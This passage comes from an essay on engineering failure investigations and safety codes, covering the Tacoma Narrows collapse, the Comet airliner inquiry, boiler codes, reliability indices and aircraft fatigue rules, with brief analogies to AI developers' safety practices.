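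A federal field engineer refused to approve the bridge because of faults in its design, but his superiors overruled him. Moisseiff told the authorities that two of his other bridges moved in a similar way, though less. Eldridge, who had objected to the new design, told a newspaper that the movement wasn't dangerous. He said the centre span was meant to rise and fall by ten feet or more as the temperature changed, so a four-foot bounce put no unexpected strain on it. This was a reasonable argument about how far the deck could bend, but it didn't address what might keep the deck moving.

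The bridge authority asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a way to steady the bridge. His team tested models, including one 54 feet long. Meanwhile workers fitted hydraulic buffers at the towers and ran diagonal ties from the cables to the deck at mid-span. They also tied the side spans to concrete blocks with cables, but these snapped in the first storm. Farquharson thought, correctly, that the flat sides of the girders were part of the problem. He suggested drilling holes in them or covering them with rounded shields. In early November the authority chose the shields and ordered the steel.

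Farquharson was at the bridge on the morning of 7 November. The deck was moving up and down about 38 times a minute in waves about three feet high. Soon after ten o'clock it suddenly started to twist instead, one side of the roadway rising as the other fell, until it was tilting 45 degrees each way. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, report that Farquharson timed the twisting with a stopwatch at 12 cycles a minute. The well-known film looks faster because technicians later copied it at the wrong speed. Three people on the bridge crawled to safety. At 11:02 a 600-foot piece of the roadway fell, and most of the rest of the centre span followed about six minutes later. The only death was a dog, which had bitten Farquharson when he tried to rescue it from a car.

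### The 1941 inquiry

The Federal Works Agency appointed three engineers to investigate: the aerodynamics expert Theodore von Kármán and the bridge engineers Othmar Ammann and Glenn Woodruff. They delivered *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* on 28 March 1941, less than five months after the collapse.

STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 2* reprints their conclusions. The design was sound against all the static forces engineers usually considered, including steady wind, and the materials and workmanship were good. Oscillations caused by wind destroyed the bridge, and its extraordinary flexibility made them possible. Engineers hadn't realised that forces known to have wrecked smaller, lighter bridges could affect one this big. The three investigators wrote that a bridge stiff enough for static forces was not necessarily stiff enough for dynamic ones.

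The investigators didn't explicitly blame Moisseiff, and they thought the agencies that paid for the bridge had been entitled to trust such experienced consultants. This implied that the fault lay in the profession's knowledge. Ammann had an interest in that conclusion, because he had worked closely with Moisseiff, and their Bronx-Whitestone Bridge also had shallow girders and moved in the wind. Eldridge blamed the designers, but the reviewers' reports support the investigators, because several engineers had reviewed the design and none had asked whether wind could make the bridge oscillate.

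They called for more experiments and analysis of how wind acts on suspension bridges. They also wrote that engineers already knew enough to build a safe suspension bridge of any feasible span, and that research would make such bridges cheaper. This meant designers could go back to heavier, stiffer bridges while they found out what had gone wrong.

### Why resonance doesn't explain the twisting

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* blamed resonance, as many physics textbooks later did. Resonance is why a child on a swing goes higher if somebody pushes once per swing. According to this explanation, the wind pushed the bridge in time with its natural rate of twisting.

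A steady wind can produce regular pushes. As air passes a blunt object, whirls of air called vortices break away from one edge and then the other. Their frequency is

f = SU / D

where U is the speed of the wind, D is the height of the object facing it, and S is a number that depends on the object's shape, about 0.11 for this deck. A wind of 42 miles an hour is 61.6 feet per second, and the girders were 8 feet deep, so

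f = 0.11 × 61.6 / 8 = 0.85 cycles per second

Published accounts usually round the calculated rate of vortex shedding to 1 cycle per second. The bridge was twisting at 0.2 cycles per second, about a quarter of the calculated rate. For the vortices to match the twisting, the wind would have had to blow at only 10 miles an hour.

The accepted explanation is flutter, in which the deck's movement determines when the wind pushes it. In *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, Green and Unruh compare this to bowing a violin. The player draws the bow steadily, but the string's movement controls how the bow grips it, so the bow's steady motion keeps the string vibrating.

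MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, which follows a 1991 paper by the engineers Billah and Scanlan, describes the twisting with an equation that can be simplified to

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here θ is the angle of the deck, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast that rate is changing. The deck's natural rate of twisting sets ω. The number b is the damping, meaning the tendency of the structure to lose energy and come to rest, and a is the wind's effect on it. In a light wind, a is negative, so the air helps to calm the deck. As the wind gets stronger, a rises through zero. Once it exceeds b, the total damping is negative and the size of the swings grows in proportion to

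e^((a − b)t/2)

where t is time. If each swing were 5% larger than the last, a twist of one degree would reach 45 degrees after 78 swings. At five seconds a swing, that takes six and a half minutes.

The investigators already had evidence of this in 1941. For their report, a Caltech professor named Dunn had put a model of a short piece of the deck in a wind tunnel and measured the damping as it twisted. Above a critical wind speed, the damping turned negative.

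What the air was doing was less clear. In 2000 the engineer Allan Larsen proposed that each time the deck passed through level, a vortex formed behind the front girder and drifted across. The low pressure inside the vortex first pulled the deck the way it was already turning, and later, from the far side, the opposite way. In Larsen's model these effects cancel if the vortex crosses the deck in exactly one cycle of twisting. In a stronger wind it crosses sooner, and the deck gains energy. If the vortex drifts at a quarter of the wind's speed, the critical speed for a deck 39 feet wide that twists once every five seconds is

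4 × 39 / 5 = 31 feet per second

or 21 miles an hour. Green and Unruh found that Larsen's model fitted the measurements near this speed but not in stronger winds, and modified it.

The bridge had been through stronger winds than that without twisting, so wind speed alone doesn't explain why it twisted that morning. The 1941 investigators thought it reasonably certain that a metal band on the north cable, which held the ties at mid-span, had slipped that morning and probably set off the twisting. Arioli and Gazzola argue that the cause was structural. They calculated that vertical waves with an amplitude of about four metres could turn into twisting without any force from the wind. But the waves Farquharson saw that morning were only about three feet (0.9 metres) high.

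Song and colleagues tested these ideas by simulating the whole span, starting from rest in a steady wind. Vortices first made the deck move up and down, and then flutter made it twist at 0.19 cycles per second, very close to the rate Farquharson had timed. Twisting took over when the vertical motion had only about a hundredth of the energy that Arioli and Gazzola's theory requires. When Song and colleagues switched off the wind, the twisting stopped growing. The deck still twisted when they prevented vertical motion. This is good evidence that wind was essential, although the simulated air was in effect much more viscous than real air. The model also left out the ties at mid-span, so it can't show whether the slipping band determined when the twisting began.

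### Measuring what nobody could calculate

A designer needs to know a, the wind's effect on damping, before building the bridge. By the mid-1930s, aeronautical engineers could calculate a for thin wings, and in 1948 Friedrich Bleich applied their theory to Tacoma. Robert Scanlan, who had studied aircraft flutter during the Second World War before turning to bridges, considered this a clear mistake. In *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, Scanlan (2002) recalls that he and his students also began by imitating wing theory, then realised that air breaks away from the edges of a blunt deck in ways the theory doesn't cover. They kept the form of the theory's equations but measured the coefficients instead of calculating them.

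These coefficients are called flutter derivatives. The most important one for Tacoma's kind of failure is A₂*, which gives the wind's effect on the damping of a twisting deck. In the equation above,

a = (ρB⁴ω / I) × A₂*

where ρ is the density of the air, B is the width of the deck, and I is the resistance of each foot of the deck to being turned. An engineer can get everything except A₂* from the drawings and a table of air densities.

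To find A₂*, the experimenters hang a short model of the deck on springs in a wind tunnel, twist it, let go and record how quickly the motion dies away. They do this in still air and then at a series of wind speeds. The change in damping gives A₂*. Like the advance ratio of a propeller, it has no units, so it can apply to a full-sized deck of the same shape. In a 1976 lecture, *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges*, Scanlan explains that the model has to match only the bridge's shape. Engineers put the real bridge's weight and stiffness into the calculation afterwards.

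The measurements also showed why wing theory had misled people. A thin wing normally flutters only when it bends and twists together. For many bridge decks, however, A₂* changes from negative to positive as the wind rises, and above some speed the deck can flutter by twisting alone.

The method has worked well. For Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, the longest suspension bridge in the world when Scanlan was writing, two research groups predicted the response of a 1:100 model of the whole bridge to well within 10%. But these predictions were checked only against a model. As with small model wings, the Reynolds number is far lower in these tests than on a real bridge. Engineers usually assume that this matters little for decks with sharp edges, because the air separates from the deck at the same places on the model and the real bridge. Scanlan called this assumption mostly unverified.

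### Safe bridges before an agreed explanation

Washington State replaced the bridge before engineers had flutter derivatives. Farquharson tested models of the old bridge and of a proposed replacement, and construction began in 1948. The new bridge opened in October 1950 on the old piers, with open trusses 33 feet deep, or 1/85 of the span. It also had a wider deck, steel gratings that let air through the roadway, and hydraulic dampers. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, wind has never damaged the new bridge.

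Scanlan and a colleague published their method for measuring flutter derivatives in 1971. As late as 2013, *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* concluded that nobody had a plausible explanation for the twisting at Tacoma. Engineers built long suspension bridges throughout that time, and Scanlan knew of no comparable collapse since 1940.

The replacement bridge is weaker evidence for wind-tunnel testing than it seems. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's design, which nobody had tested in a wind tunnel, think it would have survived too. Much of the new bridge's safety probably came from going back to deep trusses. Tests became more valuable for designing lighter decks, once designers wanted them again, and for checking existing bridges. In the 1950s, a model of a section of the Golden Gate Bridge twisted violently in a wind tunnel. The bridge's owners added bracing under the deck in about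 1955, but in 2002 Scanlan still considered the bridge's stability only marginally acceptable.

Bridge engineers could leave the explanation unsettled because they could reproduce the dangerous motion in a small model and return to an older, stiffer design. An AI developer whose new model fails in an unfamiliar way might be able to go back to an older model or restrict what the new one can do. But with competitors close behind, that could cost the company much more than a deeper truss adds to the price of a bridge.

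## What can a failure investigation establish? The Comet airliner

A de Havilland Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba on 10 January 1954, killing all 35 people on board. Investigators had much less evidence than those who studied the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, who had film of the collapse and an engineering professor who saw it. The Comet crew's last radio message cut off after the words "did you get my", and most of the wreckage sank in more than 400 feet of water.

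In May 1952, the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives the findings of a public inquiry led by a judge, Lord Cohen, with three technical assessors. Cohen stated how sure he was of each finding.

### Metal fatigue and the pressure cabin

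A piece of metal that can hold a heavy steady load may break under a much lighter one if the lighter load is applied and removed often enough. This is called metal fatigue. A small crack forms and grows a little each time the load returns, until the remaining metal can't carry the load. The higher the stress, the fewer repetitions are needed to break the metal. Engineers had been studying fatigue for about a century by 1954.

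Cracks tend to start where the stress is unusually high. A hole in a sheet of metal removes material that would have carried part of the load, so the metal beside the hole carries more. This effect, called stress concentration, can roughly triple the stress at the edge of a small round hole.

An airliner's cabin goes through one cycle of loading on every flight. The Comet cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the air inside pushed outwards with a pressure P of 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) more than the air outside. That was about half as much again as usual. In a plain cylinder of radius r with a skin of thickness t, the stress around the circumference is

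Pr / t

The Comet's cabin was 123 inches across and most of its skin was 0.028 inches thick, which gives

8.25 × 61.5 / 0.028 = 18,100 psi

The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, so the skin had plenty of strength in reserve away from the windows and doors.

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent damage and 2P without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½P and tested it to 2P. Both the company and the Air Registration Board, which set the requirements for British civil aircraft, believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail by fatigue in service.

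### Why 18,000 cycles proved so little

Around the middle of 1952, British engineers began to doubt that a strength test was enough. In June 1953, the Board proposed that manufacturers also apply 1¼P to a cabin 15,000 times. The extra quarter allowed for differences between cabins built to the same design.

De Havilland responded that summer by testing the front 26 feet of a cabin. It applied P, without the extra quarter, and by September the section had lasted 18,000 cycles. The test ended when the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring, because no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights when the tests began and the company wanted each to last 10,000.

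But de Havilland had already used the same section for its strength tests, and had twice raised the pressure to 2P. This permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched part. In later cycles the squeeze offset some of the pull, so the most vulnerable metal was under less stress than the same metal in a passenger aircraft. The company's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, knew that overloading might lengthen a cabin's life, but he thought the margin was too big for this to matter.

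The section was also only part of a cabin. De Havilland had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead, which was close enough to the windows to change the stresses around them. Cohen's assessors couldn't tell whether this made the section stronger or weaker. They thought the earlier overloading at least partly explained the section's long life. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, British rules from 1956 required fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

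Even without these faults, one long-lived specimen would have been weak evidence. Engineers at the inquiry said that when stresses are high, the lives of supposedly identical structures vary by a factor of at least nine. If de Havilland had tested the strongest cabin in a ninefold range, the weakest would have failed after 2,000 flights.

### Flying again without a cause

The airline BOAC suspended its Comet services immediately after the Elba crash. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board considered possible causes, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wings, a burst cabin and an engine fire. It thought fire was the most likely cause and recommended many modifications.

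The committee worried about defects in the window panels, but had no reason to suspect the structure of the cabin. Its chairman, Charles Abell, explained that fatigue had seemed much more likely in the wings, because gusts load them far more often than flights load the cabin. De Havilland's designers still thought their 18,000 test cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin.

Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Board, told the minister that the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. Like the first, it had left Rome and was nearing the top of its climb. Four days later the government announced that it had withdrawn the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

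Cohen blamed nobody for the decision to resume flights. There had been only one unexplained accident, and Britain and other countries did not normally ground every aircraft of a type for that. Another Comet had crashed near Calcutta in 1953, but an Indian court had attributed that crash to a violent storm, and Cohen saw no good reason to disagree. This is a fair defence of the people involved, but the practice itself is hard to defend, because the modifications could only deal with causes that somebody had thought of, and the Navy was still bringing up wreckage.

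### A Comet in a water tank

The government asked Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, to investigate both accidents. Hall's staff were struck by how similar the accidents were, and the modifications made after the first seemed to rule out many of the other possible causes. On 18 April, Hall decided to test a whole cabin for fatigue as one of several lines of inquiry.

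The RAE put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights into a specially built tank. Engineers filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. With air, a burst would have been like the explosion of a 500-pound bomb and would have destroyed the evidence. Water barely compresses, so a burst does much less damage. The engineers also bent the wings repeatedly to imitate gusts and raised the pressure to 1⅓P about once every 1,000 simulated flights.

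The cabin burst at the corner of an escape-hatch window after 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060. Algae in the water had discoloured part of the crack, which showed that the crack had existed for several cycles before it suddenly spread.

De Havilland repaired the cabin, and the RAE used strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, to estimate the stresses near the windows.

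| Stress near a window corner | psi | Share of breaking stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Havilland's calculated average over two or three inches, at pressure P | 28,000 | 43% |
| RAE's estimate at the edge of the skin, at pressure P | 43,000 | 66% |
| RAE's estimate with other flight loads and gusts added | 45,700 | 70% |

De Havilland doubted the figure of 43,000 psi because it implied a stress of 86,000 psi at 2P. The alloy breaks at 65,000 psi, yet the company's test section had survived 2P. The assessors pointed out that once metal starts to stretch permanently, its stress no longer rises in proportion to the pressure, because the metal around it takes more of the load. The stretching that had lengthened the test section's life had also helped it pass the strength test. So surviving 2P did not show that the stress at P was low everywhere.

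The 28,000 psi figure is an average stress and the 43,000 psi figure is a peak, so the two are consistent, but fatigue cracks start where the stress peaks.

### What the wreckage showed

The tank test had shown that a Comet's cabin could fail by fatigue after a few thousand flights, but not that this had happened near Elba. The Royal Navy had been searching the sea bed there since January, using television cameras for the first time in such a search. By the end of August it had recovered about 70% of the aircraft by weight, far more than anyone had expected when flights resumed.

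The RAE's investigators reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces clear, so in July the search moved back along the flight path towards Rome. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof. It had two small windows covering the aerials of the direction finder, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near a corner of the rear window. The direction of the tears showed that the roof had started to split near there.

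Marks on the wings showed that the cabin had broken first. As pieces of the cabin flew outwards, they left blue paint and scratches on the wings in a pattern that made sense only if both wings were still whole. One mark continued across the line where a wing later snapped.

To test this sequence, the RAE dropped wooden models from a balloon. The models were built to break where the real aircraft seemed to have broken, and photographs showed their pieces falling in a way that matched how the real pieces had struck the sea. Damage to the metal showed that the middle of the wing had burned for about three minutes, roughly the time it would take to fall from 30,000 feet. The fire had therefore started after the aircraft broke up.

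Investigators also suspected the engines, because one had lost its turbine disc. But the turbine shafts of all four were damaged in nearly the same way, which suggested a cause outside the engines. De Havilland's engine company hung a running engine in a frame and let it swing like a pendulum. When the engine was swinging at almost 180 degrees a second, its shaft failed in the same way. The wing had evidently pitched violently downwards with its engines still running, so the broken shaft was a result of the accident.

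Only one witness proposed a rival explanation. Bruno Jablonsky, who made wooden propellers, blamed the glue that held stiffening strips to the inside of the skin. He thought the skin might get 60 or 70°C colder than the strips in a climb and shrink enough to break the bond. The RAE had measured a difference of about 10°C in steady flight. Jablonsky objected that a climb was different, and Cohen accepted that he had a point. But Cohen rejected the theory because the glue had worked well for years in other aircraft, and joints hadn't appreciably weakened when de Havilland repeatedly heated and cooled them.

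### Mr Tye's doubt

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, agreed that the cabin had burst but wasn't fully satisfied that fatigue was the reason. The tank aircraft had lasted 3,060 flights, the Elba aircraft 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900. If 3,060 was a fair average, it seemed improbable that two aircraft would fail so much earlier.

The RAE answered that the longest of the three lives was only 3.4 times the shortest, well inside the expected range of 9 to 1. A single test couldn't show whether the tank aircraft was typical, strong or weak. Suppose the weakest cabins last a third as long as a typical one, and the strongest three times as long. If the tank aircraft was typical, cabin lives would range from 1,020 to 9,180 flights, and the Naples aircraft would fall just outside that range. If it was one of the strongest, they would range from 340 to 3,060, which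 includes all three aircraft.

From the tank test alone, Tye's doubt was therefore reasonable. But the first cabins in a fleet to fail are likely to be weak ones. The test also left out some loads, such as engine vibration, and Percy Walker, the RAE's head of structures, thought 3,060 simulated flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service. The pilots' lawyer asked him what safe life he would infer from the result. According to The Press's *Comet Inquiry* (1954), Walker replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all."

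Tye couldn't suggest another cause. He told the inquiry that the tank test by itself showed only that fatigue was possible, but that fatigue would become the most probable cause if investigators became completely confident they had eliminated everything else. Cohen adopted this approach and "unhesitatingly" concluded that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft.

Elimination is risky because it only works if the list of possible causes is complete. Abell's committee had also dealt with every cause it could think of. Cohen's conclusion was much safer because he also had positive evidence, a fatigued bolt hole close to where the cabin first split.

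He was less certain about the details. He thought the break had probably started at that bolt hole, but it might have started at a small crack made during manufacture, at the opposite corner of the same window. The Naples aircraft lay more than 3,000 feet down, too deep to salvage, and he would say only that it was "at least possible" that the cause was the same.

Cohen also found that no party had been negligent. De Havilland had exceeded the required strength, and Cohen's assessors thought that relying on tests rather than detailed stress calculations had been good engineering practice at the time. Most of the profession shared the mistake, as with the Tacoma bridge. But Cohen heard that designers could usefully apply existing methods of calculating cabin stresses more widely. An inquiry that judges a company by its industry's normal practice can clear the company even if that practice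 is poor.

### Were square windows to blame?

The popular explanation that the Comet crashed because it had square windows is partly true. The corners did raise the stress, and the FAA blames stress concentrations at the corners of "squarish" windows. But Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that the break near Elba started beside an aerial window in the roof, the break in the tank test started at an escape hatch, and nobody found where the Naples aircraft broke.

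In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) describe the passenger windows as rectangles with corners rounded to a radius of three inches, so the windows weren't really square either. They tested another Comet cabin for the RAE and found fatigue cracks at sixteen corners of windows and escape hatches. Every crack began at a rivet hole rather than at the edge of an opening, where the measured stress was highest.

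This happened because one stress concentration lay inside another. The stress at the outer row of rivets was about 20,000 psi, roughly half the stress at the edge of the opening. If a rivet hole triples that stress, the metal beside the hole is under 60,000 psi. The rivets attached a reinforcing frame, so the reinforcement had created new weak points. A later model with rounded windows, shown in the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*, also cracked from its rivet holes in tests.

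Atkinson and colleagues applied only cabin pressure, without bending the wings, and their first failure came after about twice as many cycles as in the 1954 test. They concluded that simplified tests tend to overestimate how long an aircraft will last. They also found that about 90% of the life at a given spot had been used up by the time a crack there was a quarter of an inch long, about the length at which they usually noticed one.

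Later engineers found other weaknesses in the design. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) draws on a 1987 study by the engineer Tom Swift. The bolt hole in the Elba aircraft widened at the top to fit the head of the bolt, which left a knife edge of metal. The cabin also had no straps to stop a crack from spreading, a feature that later "fail-safe" designs used more. Swift also noted that the skin would have bent as well as stretched, so the stress on its inner surface was higher than the gauges on the outside showed. Designers of the time wouldn't have included this bending in their calculations, but the tank test reproduced it because it used a real cabin.

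In 1963, nine years after the crashes, Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published a way to predict how fast a fatigue crack grows. Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, applied it to the Elba aircraft. If a is the length of the crack and N the number of flights, the growth per flight is

da/dN = A(σ√(πa))⁵

where σ is the stress and A is a constant that Withey worked out from the old tank tests. A microscope had shown a defect about 1.5 millimetres long at the bolt hole, which Withey thinks dated from manufacture. Starting from there, he calculated that the cabin would fail after 1,272 flights. It had actually made 1,290.

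Such close agreement must be partly luck. The formula raises stress to the fifth power, so a small error in the stress greatly changes the predicted life. Withey used a calculated stress of about 18,600 psi, but the RAE had measured only about 10,000 over the general skin, which would give a life of some 28,000 flights. The stress near a window was higher than the general level, though nobody knows the exact stress at that hole. The calculation still shows that a tiny flaw could plausibly have destroyed the aircraft in the time it took.

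### What the investigators had to work with

Cohen had the same tank test, experts and witnesses for the Naples crash as for the other accident, but he reached a firm conclusion only about the aircraft whose wreckage he could examine. Abell's committee also had plenty of expertise, as well as the manufacturer's full cooperation, but it had little wreckage and no spare Comet that it was willing to destroy.

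The hearings helped too. Cohen's court sat in public for 22 days, and lawyers for the pilots, the airline, the manufacturers and some of the victims' families could question the experts. De Havilland and the RAE disagreed sharply about the stresses at first but had largely settled the disagreement by the end. Tye could state his doubts openly, even though his own organisation had approved the Comet.

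De Havilland helped to build the tank, repaired the cabin so that testing could continue, and accepted a conclusion very damaging to its product. According to Aerossurance, the company also published what it had learned about design and discussed it with organisations abroad. A redesigned Comet returned to airline service in October 1958, the same month that its American competitor, the Boeing 707, entered service.

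An AI developer can make identical copies of a failed model, so it will always have one to test. But outsiders can't recover the evidence themselves if the company withholds it.

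## How findings became codes, and why codes did not end failures

An inquiry's findings protect the public only if other designers hear about and act on them. A code makes both more likely, because a profession or regulator expects every designer to follow it. The code for American steam boilers came only after decades of explosions.

### From a shoe factory to a national code

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to insurance records published in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that typical boiler pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 to 80 in 1890. By then the country had about 100,000 boilers, and more than 2,000 had exploded in ten years, a rate of at least one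 in 500 each year.

Most boiler explosions attracted only local attention. Even after the steamship *Sultana* blew up in 1865, killing more than 1,500 people, nobody established why. But in March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117, and the public demanded action. A five-person Board of Boiler Rules drafted a short document, which the state legislature endorsed. Its rules included a 25 psi limit on cast-iron boilers.

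In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company, proposed a national code. Invention & Technology notes that the committee's chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. Some manufacturers objected to any limit on pressure. John Parker, an engineer in the trade from Philadelphia, accused ASME of spreading propaganda for "state control of boiler design" and of trying to sabotage his company.

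The first edition of ASME's boiler code, dated 1914, came out in 1915 and had 114 small pages. ASME is a private society and couldn't force anyone to follow the code, but 49 states and every Canadian province eventually wrote parts of it into law. The National Board, the inspectors' organisation, aimed for "one code, one inspector, and one stamp", so that a boiler approved in one state would be accepted in another. That gave manufacturers a reason to want a common code, even if they disliked regulation.

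By 2001, according to ASME, the code had grown to more than 16,000 pages, and the pages themselves were larger. ASME calls its safety record outstanding, and accident figures give this some support. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports 2,686 accidents in 2000, mostly caused by operator error or poor maintenance. Investigators blamed faulty design or fabrication for only one death, though six others were still unexplained. The accident total for 2000 can't be compared with the 1880 figure because it includes minor incidents and vessels other than boilers.

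### The factor of safety

A code must specify how much strength is enough. Traditionally, it does this with a factor of safety, the strength of a material or part divided by the greatest stress or load the code allows. If a steel breaks at 60,000 psi and the factor is 4, the designer may load it to 15,000 psi. The margin has to cover weak batches of steel, unexpected loads, careless work and errors in the theory.

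Nobody calculated these factors from the risk of failure. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* describes a factor of 5/3 once used for buildings as a value judgement based on experience, and says that such factors have generally fallen over the past century. In 1999, for example, ASME lowered one of the main factors in the boiler code from 4 to 3.5 (Hendrix Group, *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*, 2000). The code then allowed the steel in the earlier example to carry about 17,100 psi.

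A single safety factor can also hide very different risks. A 1980 report by the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, gives the example of a tall structure in the wind. The structure's weight squeezes one side of the base with a stress of 400 psi, and the expected wind pulls on the same side with 500 psi, so the net pull is 100 psi. If the material tears at 200 psi, the designer seems to have a safety factor of two. But if the wind load is 20% higher, its pull rises to 600 psi, the net pull reaches 200 psi, and the material tears. According to the report, engineers have blamed this kind of mistake for the collapse of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge, in England.

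### The reliability index

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers developed a measure that takes account of how much strengths and loads vary. Suppose that beams of a certain design have an average strength of 150, and that the heaviest load each will meet averages 100 in the same units. Their standard deviations, which measure how widely the individual values spread around the average, are 15 for strength and 20 for load. The reliability index is the gap between the averages divided by the combined spread:

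(150 − 100) / √(15² + 20²) = 50 / 25 = 2

If strength and load are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, an index of 2 means that about 2.3% of the beams will meet a load they can't carry.

If better manufacturing and more predictable loads cut the spreads to 6 and 8, the combined spread falls to 10 and the index rises to 5, which means a failure chance of about three in ten million. The average strength is still 1.5 times the average load, so the two designs would appear equally safe if judged by a factor of safety based on averages.

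In the summer of 1979, four engineers met at the Bureau to work out load rules for American buildings on this basis. They calculated the index for many kinds of beam, column and wall designed to the codes of the time, and used typical values as their targets.

| Loads on the structure | Target index | Failure chance if the normal distribution applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own weight with occupants or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
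| Combinations that include wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Combinations that include earthquakes | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

"Failure" here means that one part reaches a defined limit, which needn't bring the building down. The probabilities also assume a normal distribution, which real loads often don't follow. The Bureau called such probabilities "notional" and recommended using them only to compare designs.

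Designers don't have to calculate any of this. For a floor beam, they multiply the weight of the structure by 1.2 and the load from occupants by 1.6, which is higher because people and furniture are less predictable than concrete. They check that the total is no more than the beam's stated strength multiplied by a factor such as 0.85. If each load is 10 tonnes, the total is 28 tonnes, so the stated strength must be at least 33 tonnes.

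The benefit was greater consistency. In *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, Galambos compared an older method with the new one for a single steel beam. The older method required 62 pounds of steel per foot and gave a reliability index of 5.6. The new method required 50 pounds per foot and gave an index of 3.5, which was still above the target.

The engineers had calibrated the new code to existing practice. They used mathematics to even out the level of safety, but they took the level itself from buildings that had mostly stood up. This is a sensible way to preserve experience that nobody can fully explain, but it also preserves the profession's blind spots. If engineers in 1939 had calculated a reliability index for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in a steady wind, it would probably have been excellent, because they weren't considering flutter. AI developers can't yet calibrate this way for very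 capable systems, because they don't have a large stock of them with a long, satisfactory record.

According to NIST's history, codes based on experience work well only while a technology is stable or changes slowly. In aviation, where designs changed quickly, regulators had to rewrite the rules on metal fatigue several times.

### Safe life and the F-111

The US Air Force accepted its B-47 bomber after a strength test, because its engineers thought overloading was the only danger to the structure. On 13 March 1958, two B-47s broke up in the air, one over Florida and the other over Oklahoma. *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000) attributes both losses to fatigue, which had destroyed the Comets four years earlier.

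The Air Force responded by requiring a "safe life" for each type of aircraft. Engineers loaded a complete airframe repeatedly in a laboratory until it failed, then divided its life by a "scatter factor", usually four, because some airframes are weaker than others. To show that a fighter could fly for 4,000 hours, the manufacturer had to test one for 16,000.

The F-111, a fighter-bomber whose wings swept back for fast flight, passed such a test. The test loads were harsher than those expected in service, so the Air Force took 16,000 simulated hours as evidence for a safe life of 6,000 hours. On 22 December 1969, an F-111 lost a wing after about 100 hours of flight.

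A steel fitting at the wing's pivot had probably cracked as it cooled during manufacture. Inspectors had checked it with magnetism, ultrasound and X-rays but missed the crack. The fitting's size and unusual shape made the magnetic test too weak, and the crack's angle hid it from the ultrasound and probably from the X-rays. The scatter factor allowed for ordinary differences between sound airframes but did not protect against a serious flaw in one aircraft, and testing a sound airframe for longer wouldn't have helped.

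Although the Air Force couldn't reproduce the failure, it tested the rest of the fleet for similar flaws by cooling each aircraft to −40°C and loading it to its design limit. Cold makes steel more brittle, so a smaller crack is enough to break it. An aircraft that survived therefore couldn't contain a crack big enough to be an immediate danger in warmer air. The Air Force repeated these tests about every 1,500 flying hours, and they caused 11 major failures on the ground. Lincoln says all 11 aircraft would otherwise have failed in service sooner than their safe life implied.

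In July 1974 the Air Force formally adopted a different approach called damage tolerance. Engineers assume every important part has a crack from the day it is made. They calculate how fast the crack will grow, and either show that it will stay harmless or schedule inspections to find it in time. Suppose a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from the smallest size inspectors can reliably detect to a dangerous one. Inspecting every 3,000 flights gives them at least two chances to find it.

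### Fail-safe and the Lusaka crash

After the Comet crashes, American civil aviation rules let a manufacturer show either that a structure would not develop fatigue cracks during its service life or that it was "fail-safe", meaning that if one part broke, the others could carry the load. Manufacturers usually chose fail-safe design.

On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 cargo aircraft was approaching Lusaka, in Zambia, when the right half of its horizontal tail came off. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all six people on board. The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* explains that Boeing's tests had shown that the tail of an earlier 707 could survive the failure of the upper strip, or chord, of its rear beam. For the 707-300, Boeing enlarged the tail and added a third chord. It also replaced part of the aluminium skin with stainless steel, because test flights had shown that the tail twisted too easily.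 Boeing didn't repeat the earlier tests because it considered them close enough to apply to the new tail.

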